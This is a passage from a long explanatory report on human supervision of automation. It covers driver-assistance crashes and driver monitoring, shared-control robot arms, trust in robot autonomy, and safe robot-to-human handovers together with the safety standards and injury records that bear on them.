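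Requiring hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes in the Volvo experiments either. Nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement hit the object, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the result may not apply to other failures. If the car steers the wrong way, a driver already holding the wheel may be able to correct it by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers coped better when the car responded to ignored reminders to look at the road by demanding hands on the wheel.

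The newer method uses a camera and software that estimates where the driver is looking. Ford's version sorts the driver's gaze into zones such as the windscreen, the central screen and the footwells, and counts the driver as attentive only when looking at the windscreen. This measures attention more directly than torque does, but the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes exposed two weaknesses in how Ford used it.

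In San Antonio, brief glances at the road kept resetting the five-second timer. To earn top ratings from Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, a car must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, and also when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. Only a look at the road lasting two full seconds resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for at least nine of his last 13 seconds, so such a count would have been close to its limit at impact. It might have reached the limit much earlier if he never looked at the road for two unbroken seconds between his two alerts, but the data do not show whether he did.

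In Philadelphia, the difficulty was where the driver was looking. NTSB investigators had someone in a similar car look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, and the software consistently classified this person as looking through the windscreen. The camera is on the steering column, where it can see the driver's face but not an object between the wheel and the windscreen. It also isn't designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

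Manufacturers could fix both weaknesses, and regulators are pushing them to. Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to have systems that warn distracted drivers. The NTSB wants similar requirements in the United States. Better cameras should help drivers notice the hazard, which is the first step in responding to a silent failure. In the Volvo experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road.

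No camera can show whether a driver looking at a stopped car understands that they will have to avoid it themselves. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car is only assisting. The second option becomes harder as drivers gain experience, because every uneventful journey gives them another reason to think the car can manage by itself.

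### Confusion over who is in control

Drivers can also misunderstand which part of the driving is theirs while the system is working normally. In *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2024), Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan vehicles about what happens when they steer within their lane, for instance to give a lorry more room. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems kept helping to steer, while those from Tesla and General Motors switched lane centring off.

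Most owners of all four makes believed that their system stayed on. A Tesla or General Motors driver who believed this could move over for a lorry, relax their grip and leave nobody steering. Many owners whose system required hands on the wheel also thought they could use it hands-free for long periods. To take part, owners had to use the technology at least sometimes and find three pieces of information about it on a picture of their car's display.

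The roles can also change often during a single trip. The Ford in San Antonio recorded about ten minutes of the trip, ending five and a half minutes before the crash. In that time it switched repeatedly between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise, and twice alerted the driver to put his hands back on the wheel.

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and went through the wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver told police that he had switched on the self-driving software, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

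Both accounts could be true, since a driver can switch the software on and then override it. The pedal data show that he pressed the accelerator, but not whether he meant to or knew that doing so would override the software. The crash is therefore poor evidence of overtrust, which would mean he relied on the car to do something it couldn't. NHTSA was also looking into the crash.

Tesla now calls the software Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after regulators and others complained that the original name, Full Self-Driving, was misleading. The driver has to watch the road at all times. A separate NHTSA investigation, which concerns silent failures more directly, began in 2024 after crashes in which the software did not alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. About two months before the Katy crash, NHTSA upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis, which could lead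 to a recall of 3.2 million cars.

When an unreliable alert fails to appear, it can leave people falsely reassured as well as unwarned. A driver who has received a warning in fog before may take silence to mean that the cameras can see well enough. The driver also sees poorly in fog, which makes it harder to notice what the car has missed.

In Europe, UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. A car approved under it must monitor whether the driver is engaged and give escalating warnings if not. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, an older UN rule on steering systems required cars to check only the driver's hands, with a visual warning after 15 seconds off the wheel and a sound after 30. The Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised system under Regulation 171 in April 2026 but kept its safety review secret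 at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). In September, Popa expected an EU-wide vote on the system in October.

Popa also described two fatal crashes in October 2025 in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged had stopped in live motorway lanes, where other vehicles hit them. Tesla withheld its account of what happened and the software version from the public crash reports, calling them confidential business information. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the software stopped the cars by mistake, stopped them because the drivers were not responding, or did not stop them at all. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported more fatal crashes in which, according to the records, one of Tesla's systems was engaged. The public versions of those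 records were also redacted.

### The failures that drivers catch

Even complete crash reports would be weak evidence of how well people supervise, because a driver who brakes in time usually leaves no report. Researchers call this a denominator problem, because they can count the crashes but not the silent failures that could have caused one. A hundred crashes would mean that supervision failed half the time if drivers had faced 200 silent failures, but only once in 10,000 times if they had faced a million.

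Let m be the number of hazards per mile that the machine does not handle, and s the share of those hazards that the driver deals with in time. If every hazard that both of them miss causes a crash, then

crashes per mile = m × (1 − s)

Suppose one car misses a hazard every 100,000 miles, and its drivers catch 99% of those misses. Another car misses one only every 10 million miles, but its drivers catch none. Both cars crash once every 10 million miles, so an investigator who looked only at the crashes could not tell that the first group of drivers supervised almost perfectly and the second did not supervise at all. Crashes can also become rarer as a machine improves, even while its drivers pay less attention.

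Crash counts are unreliable. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 such crashes and Ford 35, according to the NTSB. This difference does not necessarily mean that Tesla's cars crash more often, because they usually notify the company of a crash automatically, whereas Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called.

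In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with these systems switched on. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes but not miles, so the public can't calculate a crash rate from it.

Comparing cars with and without the technology avoids some of these difficulties. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Nissan and BMW vehicles with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than similar ones with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, likewise said in March 2026 that hands-free systems are convenient but do not improve safety (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety*, 2026). But the vehicles in the comparison dated from 2013 to 2019, and their drivers would not have had the systems on all the time. The result also combines the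 system's performance with the driver's.

To measure supervision directly, researchers would need to know how often drivers stepped in because the car had missed something. Cars already record some of the necessary data, but Ford's records from San Antonio, for example, do not show whether the driver or the system switched modes. Even a clear record of a driver braking would not show whether the car would have braked by itself a moment later.

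## Sharing control continuously with a robot

The drivers in the Volvo experiments had almost nothing to do until an object appeared in their lane. Shared autonomy might avoid that problem, because the person keeps steering alongside the robot.

Much of this research is meant for people who have lost the use of their arms and control a robot arm instead. Controlling a gripper's position and orientation takes six numbers, three for each. An ordinary joystick supplies only two or three at once, so steering the arm unaided is slow and tiring. If the robot can work out what the person is reaching for, it can supply the rest.

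### Inferring the goal

Suppose two cups are on a table, and the software starts by giving each a 50% chance of being the one the person wants. It assumes that people usually push the joystick towards their goal, though not always accurately. If a push to the left is three times as likely from someone who wants the left cup as from someone who wants the right one, the first such push raises the probability of the left cup to 75%. A second raises it to 90% and a third to about 96%.

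Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, divide assistance into predicting what the user wants and deciding how much influence the prediction should have. They call the second part arbitration, and show that several existing methods fit one rule:

executed command = (1 − a) × person's command + a × robot's command

The number a lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person has full control, and at 1 the joystick has no effect. In many designs, a rises with the robot's confidence in its prediction.

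### When the person and the robot disagree

The person may have pushed left three times only to get the arm around a bottle. They now push right, towards the cup they wanted all along, while the robot is still heading for the left cup. Call the person's command +1 and the robot's −1. If a is 0.8, the executed command is

0.2 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

The arm moves left at more than half speed while the person pushes the joystick fully to the right.

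When the two commands are equal and opposite, the result is 1 − 2a, so the arm moves the person's way only if a is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it stops. More generally, when a person pushes with strength h against a robot pushing with strength r, the arm moves the person's way if a is less than h / (h + r). With a at 0.8, the person would have to push more than four times as hard as the robot, which the joystick may not allow.

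Pushing back also gives the robot new evidence. If rightward pushes are as informative as leftward ones, three of them bring the probability of the left cup back down to 50%. A robot that lowers *a* as that probability falls will soon yield to the operator, but the arm may already have knocked something over.

The correction can fail if the person wants something the robot doesn't know about. Suppose the goal is a spoon just beyond the left cup. Every push towards the spoon looks like a push towards the cup, so the robot becomes more confident in the wrong goal. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, propose that the robot check whether any goal it knows explains the person's commands. If none does, it returns control, watches the person do the task and learns the new goal. In the spoon example, this would help only once the person's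 movements stopped looking like an attempt to reach the cup.

Dragan and Srinivasa compared timid assistance, which leaves most of the control to the user, with aggressive assistance, which takes over much more of it. Suppose a, the robot's weight in the blending rule, is 0.3 for timid assistance and 0.8 for aggressive assistance. If the correct command is +1, the person manages only +0.5, and the robot has the right goal, timid assistance produces +0.65 and aggressive assistance +0.9. If the robot has the wrong goal and commands −1 while the person commands +1, timid assistance produces +0.4, which is still in the person's direction, but aggressive assistance produces −0.6, which is in the wrong direction.

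Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from their user study that the right amount of assistance depends on the context, including who the user is and how confident the robot is in itself and in the user. A robot with good reason for its confidence should help a lot, but an overconfident one will resist the person most strongly when it is wrong.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that must settle on one goal before helping can't do much early in a movement, when it can't yet tell the goals apart. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell proposed a way around this in 2015. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises their approach: the robot keeps a belief about the person's goal and chooses actions that minimise the expected remaining cost. If both cups are at the far end of the table, moving forward brings the arm closer to either one. The robot can therefore help immediately, even if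 it assigns them equal probability, and wait for more input before turning left or right.

In Javdani and colleagues' user study, people finished faster and with less input when the robot helped without first predicting a single goal than when it predicted a goal and then blended its commands with theirs. But their opinions were mixed, because some felt they were giving up control in exchange for speed.

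### Less effort without more satisfaction

The same divergence appeared among people with spinal cord injuries. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, trained ten of them to use a robot arm designed for a wheelchair, in weekly sessions over three weeks. One group directed each movement of the arm, while the other clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it. The study compared manual control with supervised autonomy, so it bears on how much control people want but not on blending human and robot control.

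By the end, both groups took about the same time to finish a task. The autonomous group put in significantly less effort but was not correspondingly more satisfied. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier report on the study by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, gives average satisfaction scores of 2.00 for the autonomous group and 2.19 for the manual group on a scale from −3 to +3. With ten people, that difference could easily be chance. In interviews, users said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge when they steered it themselves.

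The earlier report describes the autonomous group as faster, but the 2012 paper found similar times at the end of the study. Practice may explain the difference, since the manual group became much quicker over the three weeks, while the autonomous group mainly became more consistent.

Satisfaction was also strongly correlated with the number of clicks autonomous users needed to do the tasks (−0.9): the more clicks, the less satisfied they were. The correlation was much weaker among manual users (−0.3). Kim and colleagues took this to mean that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a robot's. That is plausible, but the correlations come from only a handful of people in each group.

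*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) studied the feeling of control more directly. Its 24 participants steered a robot arm with a joystick and set the level of assistance with a dial. More robot autonomy reduced their sense of agency, the feeling that they were causing the movement. The researchers suggest that part of this feeling could be estimated from the difference between the user's command and the executed one. In the conflict over the cups, that difference is 1.6 with aggressive assistance and 0.6 with timid assistance.

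A designer who looks only at speed may therefore build a robot that people choose not to use. Some of those people will give up help they need, a problem Parasuraman and Riley called disuse.

### Steering a robot with a learned policy

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model instead of working from a list of known objects. The model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It can attempt many tasks but often fails when the scene differs from its training data. In one simulated test by Zhou and colleagues, the model's success rate fell to 22.9% when the object was at least 15 centimetres from its usual place. With an expert user correcting it, the rate stayed above 90%.

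Zhou and colleagues applied the blending rule to this kind of model without inferring the user's goal. The robot's command is whatever the model produces. When the user lets go of the controls, a is 1 and the model alone controls the robot. When the user steers, one of three methods sets a. Fourteen people tried all three in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm that they watched through a webcam.

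| Who steers | Value of a while the person steers | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | No person involved | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 0 throughout | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Both, equal blend | 0.5 | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Both, blend based on agreement | Higher when the commands agree | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Both, full takeover | 0 | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, the equal blend was no more successful than unaided steering and did not reduce people's workload. Zhou and colleagues think the workload stayed high because one task required people to keep moving in the opposite direction to the model. Equal and opposite commands cancel out in an equal blend, which would also explain the poor success rate.

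The agreement-based version avoids this by calculating a from the angle θ between the two commands:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

The value of a is 0.998 when the person and the model push in the same direction and 0.002 when they push in opposite directions, so the person has almost complete control as soon as they push straight back.

Partial disagreement is harder to handle. If an obstacle is directly ahead, the model might steer diagonally left around it while the person steers diagonally right. The commands are then at right angles, so a is 0.5. The leftward and rightward parts cancel, and the arm goes straight into the obstacle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that blending can cause such collisions. Full takeover prevents them because the model has no influence while the person steers.

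They also tested the system at home with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. With the real arm, sharing control cut his task times by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged. But he rated the workload higher with the shared methods (37 to 44 out of 100) than when steering alone (27.5), and he ranked steering alone first. He had received no training in the shared methods and did not know which one was active, so he might have come to like them with practice.

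Inferring goals may still be worthwhile with learned policies. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a method that infers the user's goal without limiting the user to a fixed set of tasks. Eleven of 12 users preferred it to the alternatives, including Zhou and colleagues' system, and the twelfth preferred direct control. Users also spent less time steering with the new method.

Another approach is to reduce the robot's authority when its perception becomes unreliable. *SPIRIT* (2026) tested such a system with 15 people, adding noise to the robot's three-dimensional picture of the scene. A comparison system that could not reduce its authority succeeded 40% of the time. To protect the hardware, the researchers simulated that system's failure by shaking the guidance rapidly back and forth, and they note that even 40% may be unrealistically high for a real failure. Adjusting authority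 also helps only if the robot can tell that it is uncertain, because a robot that is confident in a wrong perception will keep its authority.

Users may learn to work around such failures. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), a person controlled a mobile robot at home through electrical signals from their muscles. The robot failed to recognise household objects in ways that laboratory tests rarely reveal. Over several sessions, the user learned to place objects within the camera's view and to ask for a "cup with lid" instead of a "cup". By the last day, the user completed tasks faster with shared autonomy than with direct control, with a similar workload. The user could learn where the robot needed help because they could see when it had failed to find the cup.

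### When operators switch autonomy off

When a robot lets its operator choose between modes, researchers can see when people want control back. For *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people drive a real robot through a slalom course and made its autonomous mode unreliable for part of some runs. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, describes the task. Boxes along the course carried directions such as "turn right", which the operator could read through the robot's camera. The robot appeared to read codes on the same boxes, and its staged failures looked like misreadings. Operators could choose the turns themselves or let the robot choose.

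After each wrong turn, a recorded voice announced the total so far and the penalty. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues found that only 39 of 400 mode switches, in either direction, followed a warning in the three conditions where reliability varied. Operators switched most often when reliability dropped in the middle of a run.

Among people who did switch after a warning, those who let more warnings accumulate reported less trust in the robot but spent more time in autonomous mode. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that these operators could not tell the robot's failures from their own and settled for the easier mode. But the robot's staged failures happened in autonomous mode, so a simpler explanation may be that people who used that mode more gave the robot more opportunities to fail.

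The timing of failures also affected trust. In the 2012 experiment, trust ratings collected after each run fell most when the robot had failed in the middle or near the end. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) asked operators to press buttons during the run to report changes in their trust. These reports showed a loss of trust after early failures that a questionnaire at the end would have missed. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's performance. A questionnaire after an hour's work may therefore be a poor guide to whether the operator trusted the robot when it failed.

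In the 2013 experiment, some operators could also see how confident the robot was. Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that this feedback did not change their trust but improved their choice of mode. It also increased their workload and made them switch modes more often. Yanco, who took part in the research, recommends showing such feedback only when the robot is failing. The comparison needs some caution because the 16 people who got feedback averaged 22 years old, while the 12 who did not averaged 37. Younger operators might switch modes more readily with or without feedback.

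The team's accounts differ on whether feedback affects trust. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, states that feedback can improve trust. It also reports that operators trusted the robot more when they knew less about its situation. This may be because they noticed fewer of its mistakes, in which case their higher trust would be a warning sign.

### Does steering keep people attentive?

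Endsley and Kiris's work on navigation decisions suggests that people who keep choosing actions should stay more aware than people who only watch. Shared autonomy seems to apply this idea, but the person may spend much of the time not steering. In Zhou and colleagues' user study, people sharing control steered for less than half the time on average. In one set of simulated tasks, an expert user steered for only 11% to 30% of the time. The rest of the time, the model worked alone while the person supervised, much like the driver of a Level 2 car. Researchers usually count less steering as a success because it means less work for the user. But if steering is what keeps people attentive, steering less would make them less attentive.

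Even constant steering might not require much attention. When the robot has the right goal and a is 0.8, only a fifth of any error in the person's command reaches the arm. This helps someone with a tremor, but it also means a person can push the joystick roughly in the right direction, think about something else and still pick up the cup.

Zhou and colleagues measured success, time, workload and preference, but not attention. Some more direct evidence comes from haptic shared control in cars, in which the driver feels the automation's suggestions as forces on the steering wheel or pedal. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2% of cases with haptic shared control and 21.2% with manual control. Mulder and colleagues later argued that sharing control keeps drivers involved. The collision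 figures show that the forces helped drivers avoid the obstacle, but not that drivers were more attentive than they would have been while monitoring a car that steered itself.

*Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) describes an experiment designed to make that comparison. After eight minutes of driving, the system silently stopped detecting the car in front. The accelerator then went down by itself in the fully automated condition, while in the shared condition it became less stiff under the driver's foot. The researchers predicted that drivers sharing control would keep a larger gap and have fewer collisions.

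Even if drivers in the shared condition were safer, they were not necessarily paying more attention. They could feel the pedal change, which gave them some sign of the failure, and they already had a foot on it. Those may be good enough reasons for a car maker to share control, but neither advantage would help someone using a joystick that transmits no forces, who has to see that the arm is going the wrong way. Eight minutes is also far too short to reproduce the effect of months of reliable driving.

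The opposite claim, that shared control makes people careless, is no better established. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, warns that users may become complacent and lose skills. It also warns about systems that handle the easy parts of a task and withdraw when it becomes difficult, which is when the user most needs help. Both concerns are reasonable given what happens with other automation, but the review does not measure how often either problem occurs in shared control.

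A robot arm would be convenient for testing both claims. One group could share control of the arm with software. After an hour of helping correctly, the software could start moving the arm towards the wrong cup, and researchers could time how long people took to steer against it. A second group could watch the arm work alone and use a joystick to overrule it. To separate the effect of attention from the effect of already having a hand on the controls, both groups could hold the joystick throughout, and eye tracking could show when each person first looked at the wrong cup.

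## Cobots: passing objects and working side by side

A person and a robot also share control when one passes the other an object. Both hold it briefly, and either can let go too soon or too late. A dropped part usually matters less than a missed obstacle on a motorway, but a factory worker might take hundreds of parts from a robot arm each shift, with their hands inside its reach every time.

### How an object changes hands

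Suppose a robot brings a worker a screwdriver. The robot moves towards the worker with the tool held close (approach), then stretches out its arm to offer the handle (signal). The worker grasps the handle (contact) and starts to lift, shifting part of the tool's weight from the gripper to the worker's hand (shared load). Once the worker can hold the tool alone, the gripper opens (release).

People manage the shared load by adjusting how hard they squeeze. *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers* distinguishes grip force, which a person's fingers apply to the object, from load force, the share of its weight that the person carries. Chan, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *Grip forces and load forces in handovers*, measured both while 18 people in pairs passed each other weighted objects. Each person's grip force rose and fell steadily with their load force, except when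 one of the pair was carrying very little.

Suppose a bottle weighs 5 newtons (about half a kilogram) and each newton of grip can hold up one newton of weight. The giver squeezes with 7 newtons to be safe. When the receiver has taken half the weight, 2.5 newtons of grip would be enough, so the giver can relax to 3.5 newtons and keep the same 40% margin.

Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020) conclude from such measurements, in their review *Object Handovers*, that the giver keeps the object safe while the receiver sets the timing. Givers also respond to what they see, letting go faster when the receiver reaches faster.

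A robot that releases a screwdriver before the worker has a firm hold will drop it. If it releases too late, the worker has to tug and may jerk backwards when the gripper opens. Most of the robots in the review let go completely when they detected a pull.

Some researchers have tried to make robots copy people more closely. Chan (2012), in *A human-inspired controller for robot-human object handovers*, turned the grip measurements into a release rule for a robot, and a user study found it more efficient and intuitive than existing rules. Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2023), in *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications*, recorded 8,672 handovers between 13 pairs of people and used them to design another release rule.

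### Agreeing on the moment

Before making contact, the giver and receiver have to agree on what to pass, when and where. *Towards Seamless Human-Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes how five pairs of people did this while one person fetched household objects for the other, who was reading a magazine or packing a box.

Givers carried the object with both hands 66% of the time, although none of the objects was heavy. As they arrived, those givers dropped one hand and held the object out with the other. The researchers think the two-handed posture showed that the giver was not yet ready to hand over. Givers usually began reaching out before they stopped walking, but not if the receiver wasn't paying attention. Receivers often made a grabbing gesture, especially for objects that would be a nuisance to drop, such as a tray holding a glass of water.

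In a second study, researchers used cues that came just before a person reached to correctly predict the start of the reach in 89% of cases. People have therefore often agreed on a handover before either extends a hand. A robot that responds only to a pull on the object does not use these cues.

Handovers also depend on the robot's own signals. In *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs* (2011), Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues analysed a public demonstration in which HERB, a two-armed home robot, offered visitors drinks. In 29 handovers to people new to the robot, the visitor tried to take the drink too early 15 times and needed prompting from the demonstrator seven times. The other seven handovers went smoothly. HERB's arm was already in its final position while the robot was still turning towards the visitor, so its movement didn't show when it was ready.

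The researchers then tested two possible improvements with 24 people. One was a distinctive handing pose, with the arm fully extended. In the other, the robot carried the bottle close to itself, then made a distinct movement into the handing pose. Half the participants watched the robot approach, while the other half did a task on a computer.

When HERB drove up with its arm already extended, nine people reached for the bottle too early. Six of them took hold of it while the robot was still driving and held on until they got it. Three participants reached too early when HERB drove up with its arm in a less distinctive pose, and nobody did when it made a distinct movement into the handing pose. People evidently took an extended arm as an offer even when the robot wasn't ready.

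The distinctive pose did not significantly reduce how long HERB waited for people to take the bottle. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that the pose made little difference because participants already knew that every approach would end in a handover. The pose might be more useful in a factory, where an arm may be moving a part for reasons other than a handover.

Busy participants often waited for the robot, HERB, to stop before reaching for the bottle, so they spent less time tugging at it while HERB was still gripping it. A worker fitting parts is probably more like them than like the participants who watched the robot throughout its motion.

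The timing of a handover can also influence how people respond to the robot afterwards. Ortenzi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot deliberately released an object late. People then looked at its head more and followed its suggestions more often, although a late release is no evidence that a robot gives good advice.

### How often handovers succeed

The most common measure of handovers is the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Ortenzi and colleagues point out that it does not show why handovers fail, and that rates from separate studies are hard to compare because procedures differ. Most of the studies they reviewed used only one kind of object, often a bottle. Few asked the receiver to do anything with the object afterwards, so a robot could hand over a screwdriver blade first and still be counted as successful.

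They also recommend recording how long the handover takes and how long the receiver needs to finish the next task. Their proposed questionnaire covers fluency, trust and whether the person and the robot seem to share a goal.

In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, Li, Shao and Hsu (2026) tested three release rules with a wider range of objects. Twelve people each received ten objects under each rule, from a set of 30 rigid items. The researchers blindfolded the participants so they could not make up for the robot's mistakes.

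| The gripper opens when | Success rate | Workload (0–100, lower is better) | Usability (0–100, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person applies more than 1 newton of force | 67.5% | 28.9 | 67.9 |
| The person supports at least 80% of the weight | 65.0% | 39.3 | 56.5 |
| Small test movements indicate a firm grasp | 97.5% | 34.6 | 63.5 |

Under the simple force rule, the robot often dropped objects as soon as they touched the person's hand. The weight rule worked poorly with very light and very heavy objects. For a toothbrush, it required an upward push of only half a newton, so an accidental touch from below could make the robot let go. With heavy objects, some people had a good hold but did not lift hard enough, so the robot kept its grip until they gave up.

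Under the third rule, the robot moves the object slightly up and down to test the person's grip. More sensitive sensors alone would not be enough, because a light touch and a firm grasp can produce the same force on a stationary gripper. A hand resting underneath the object resists only the downward movement, while a hand holding it resists both. The gripper opens when the robot's model predicts, with 99% confidence, that the person can support half the weight and push with half a newton in either direction.

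A success rate of 97.5% means three failures in 120 handovers. At that rate, handing over 200 parts in a shift would still produce five failures. A sighted worker with some practice would probably do better than the blindfolded participants. Soft items such as cables, which the experiment left out, might be harder to hand over.

Participants rated the simple force rule slightly better than the test movements on workload and usability, although it failed in about a third of handovers. With only 12 participants, the difference in ratings could be due to chance. Still, judging a robot by ratings alone could mislead, because a robot that lets go quickly may feel easy to use even when it drops things. One participant complained that the more careful robot sometimes took too long to check.

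### Limiting distance and force

A robot arm can also injure someone by hitting or trapping them. Most industrial robots do not sense their surroundings, as Murashov et al. note in a paper on workplace health, so factories traditionally put them behind fences. People who work next to a moving arm need other protection, and there are two main methods.

Speed-and-separation monitoring uses sensors to track how far away people are, and slows or stops the robot before it can touch anyone. The required distance depends on how far the person and the robot can each move before the robot stops.

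Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm about 0.25. With a margin of 0.2 metres for sensor errors and outstretched hands, the system has to trigger the stop when they are 1.09 metres apart. If the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and stops in 0.1 seconds, about 0.56 metres is enough. A robot that slows down as people approach can therefore let them come closer before it has to stop.

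Power-and-force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure anyone. According to *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, the international specification ISO/TS 15066 prohibits collisions that exceed a person's pain threshold for pressure. Designers therefore have to limit both the arm's force and its speed. Halving the arm's speed reduces its kinetic energy to a quarter.

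How much a collision hurts depends on the person, the part of the body and the size of the contact surface. A force of 100 newtons produces a thousand times more pressure at a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre than when spread over ten square centimetres of padding. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments by the German Aerospace Center with a lightweight robot made for working near people. With collision detection switched off, sharp tools penetrated deep into soft tissue.

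Separation monitoring and force limiting suit different kinds of handover. Under separation monitoring, the arm has to stop before a worker can reach it, so the worker takes the part from a stationary robot. Li and colleagues' test movements happen while the person is touching the object, so in a factory they would need force limiting.

### The 2025 safety standard

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, now covers both methods. The new edition of its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself. The second part covers the complete installation and incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066.

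The new edition does not use the term "collaborative robot". Van der Hoeven (2025) reports in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the American version also replaces "cobot" with "collaborative application". Only an application can be collaborative, and the second part (ISO, 2025) defines an application to include the tool, the workpiece and the program as well as the arm. An arm that is safe while it carries a foam block may be dangerous with a knife, so a buyer can't make a workplace safe just by choosing an arm sold as a cobot.

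The integrator, the company that assembles the installation, has to check the safety settings and the limits on contact with the body. The ISO standard's annex on separation distances is binding, but its annex on contact limits is only informative. The standard covers misuse that the integrator could reasonably foresee. It does not cover household robots such as HERB, or the hazards of an arm travelling on a mobile platform.

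### Protection that doesn't depend on attention

Force limits reduce L, the loss when nobody catches a failure, in the rule that checking is worthwhile when d × p × L > c. Suppose an arm moves unexpectedly into a worker's space once in 10,000 cycles. If the resulting injury costs $50,000 on average, these movements cost $5 per cycle when nobody is watching. If force limits reduce the injury to a bruise that costs $50, the cost per cycle falls to half a cent.

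The protection does not depend on d, so it is the same for a worker who would never have noticed the movement. Even perfect vigilance would now save only half a cent per cycle, so a worker who stops watching for unexpected movements may be behaving sensibly rather than complacently. The driver in San Antonio had no comparable protection, because nothing had made a collision at 74.7 mph harmless. Restrictions on what an AI agent may do likewise provide protection that does not depend on the operator noticing a problem.

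Force limits protect only against harm from contact with the robot. They do not stop it from dropping a heavy part on someone's foot or handing over the wrong bolt. They also depend on the integrator setting them correctly, but the integrator has days to test the settings, far longer than the fraction of a second a worker has to pull a hand away.

The success of cobots could encourage overtrust elsewhere. A worker whose cobot always stops on contact may expect the same from a conventional robot nearby, or from the same cobot after someone has fitted a sharper tool. Lee and See would call this unspecific trust. The risk is plausible, but the injury records are not detailed enough to show whether it has hurt anyone.

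### Injury records

US government data attribute 41 deaths to robots over 26 years, according to ISHN's *The human robot interface*. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the deaths, and 78% of the deaths involved a robot striking the worker.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in severe injury reports held by the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of the accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mostly fractures to the legs and feet.

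These figures do not separate cobots from conventional robots, since a cobot bolted to a bench also counts as stationary. Finger amputations and head fractures suggest machines without effective force limits, but these could have been conventional robots or badly configured cobots. Severe injury reports also leave out minor injuries, so a cobot that regularly bruised people would not appear in them.

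Compensation claims can include less serious injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* found that 75.7% of claims involved robotic arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. Few factories had cobots in the early part of that period, so this category may include conventional arms that people worked beside. The figure therefore does not show that cobots caused three-quarters of the injuries. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 57.9% of the claims. Limiting the arm's force would not necessarily prevent the 20.6% that came from overexertion and similar strain. The claims cost over $8.3 million, nearly all of it for injuries that kept people off work.

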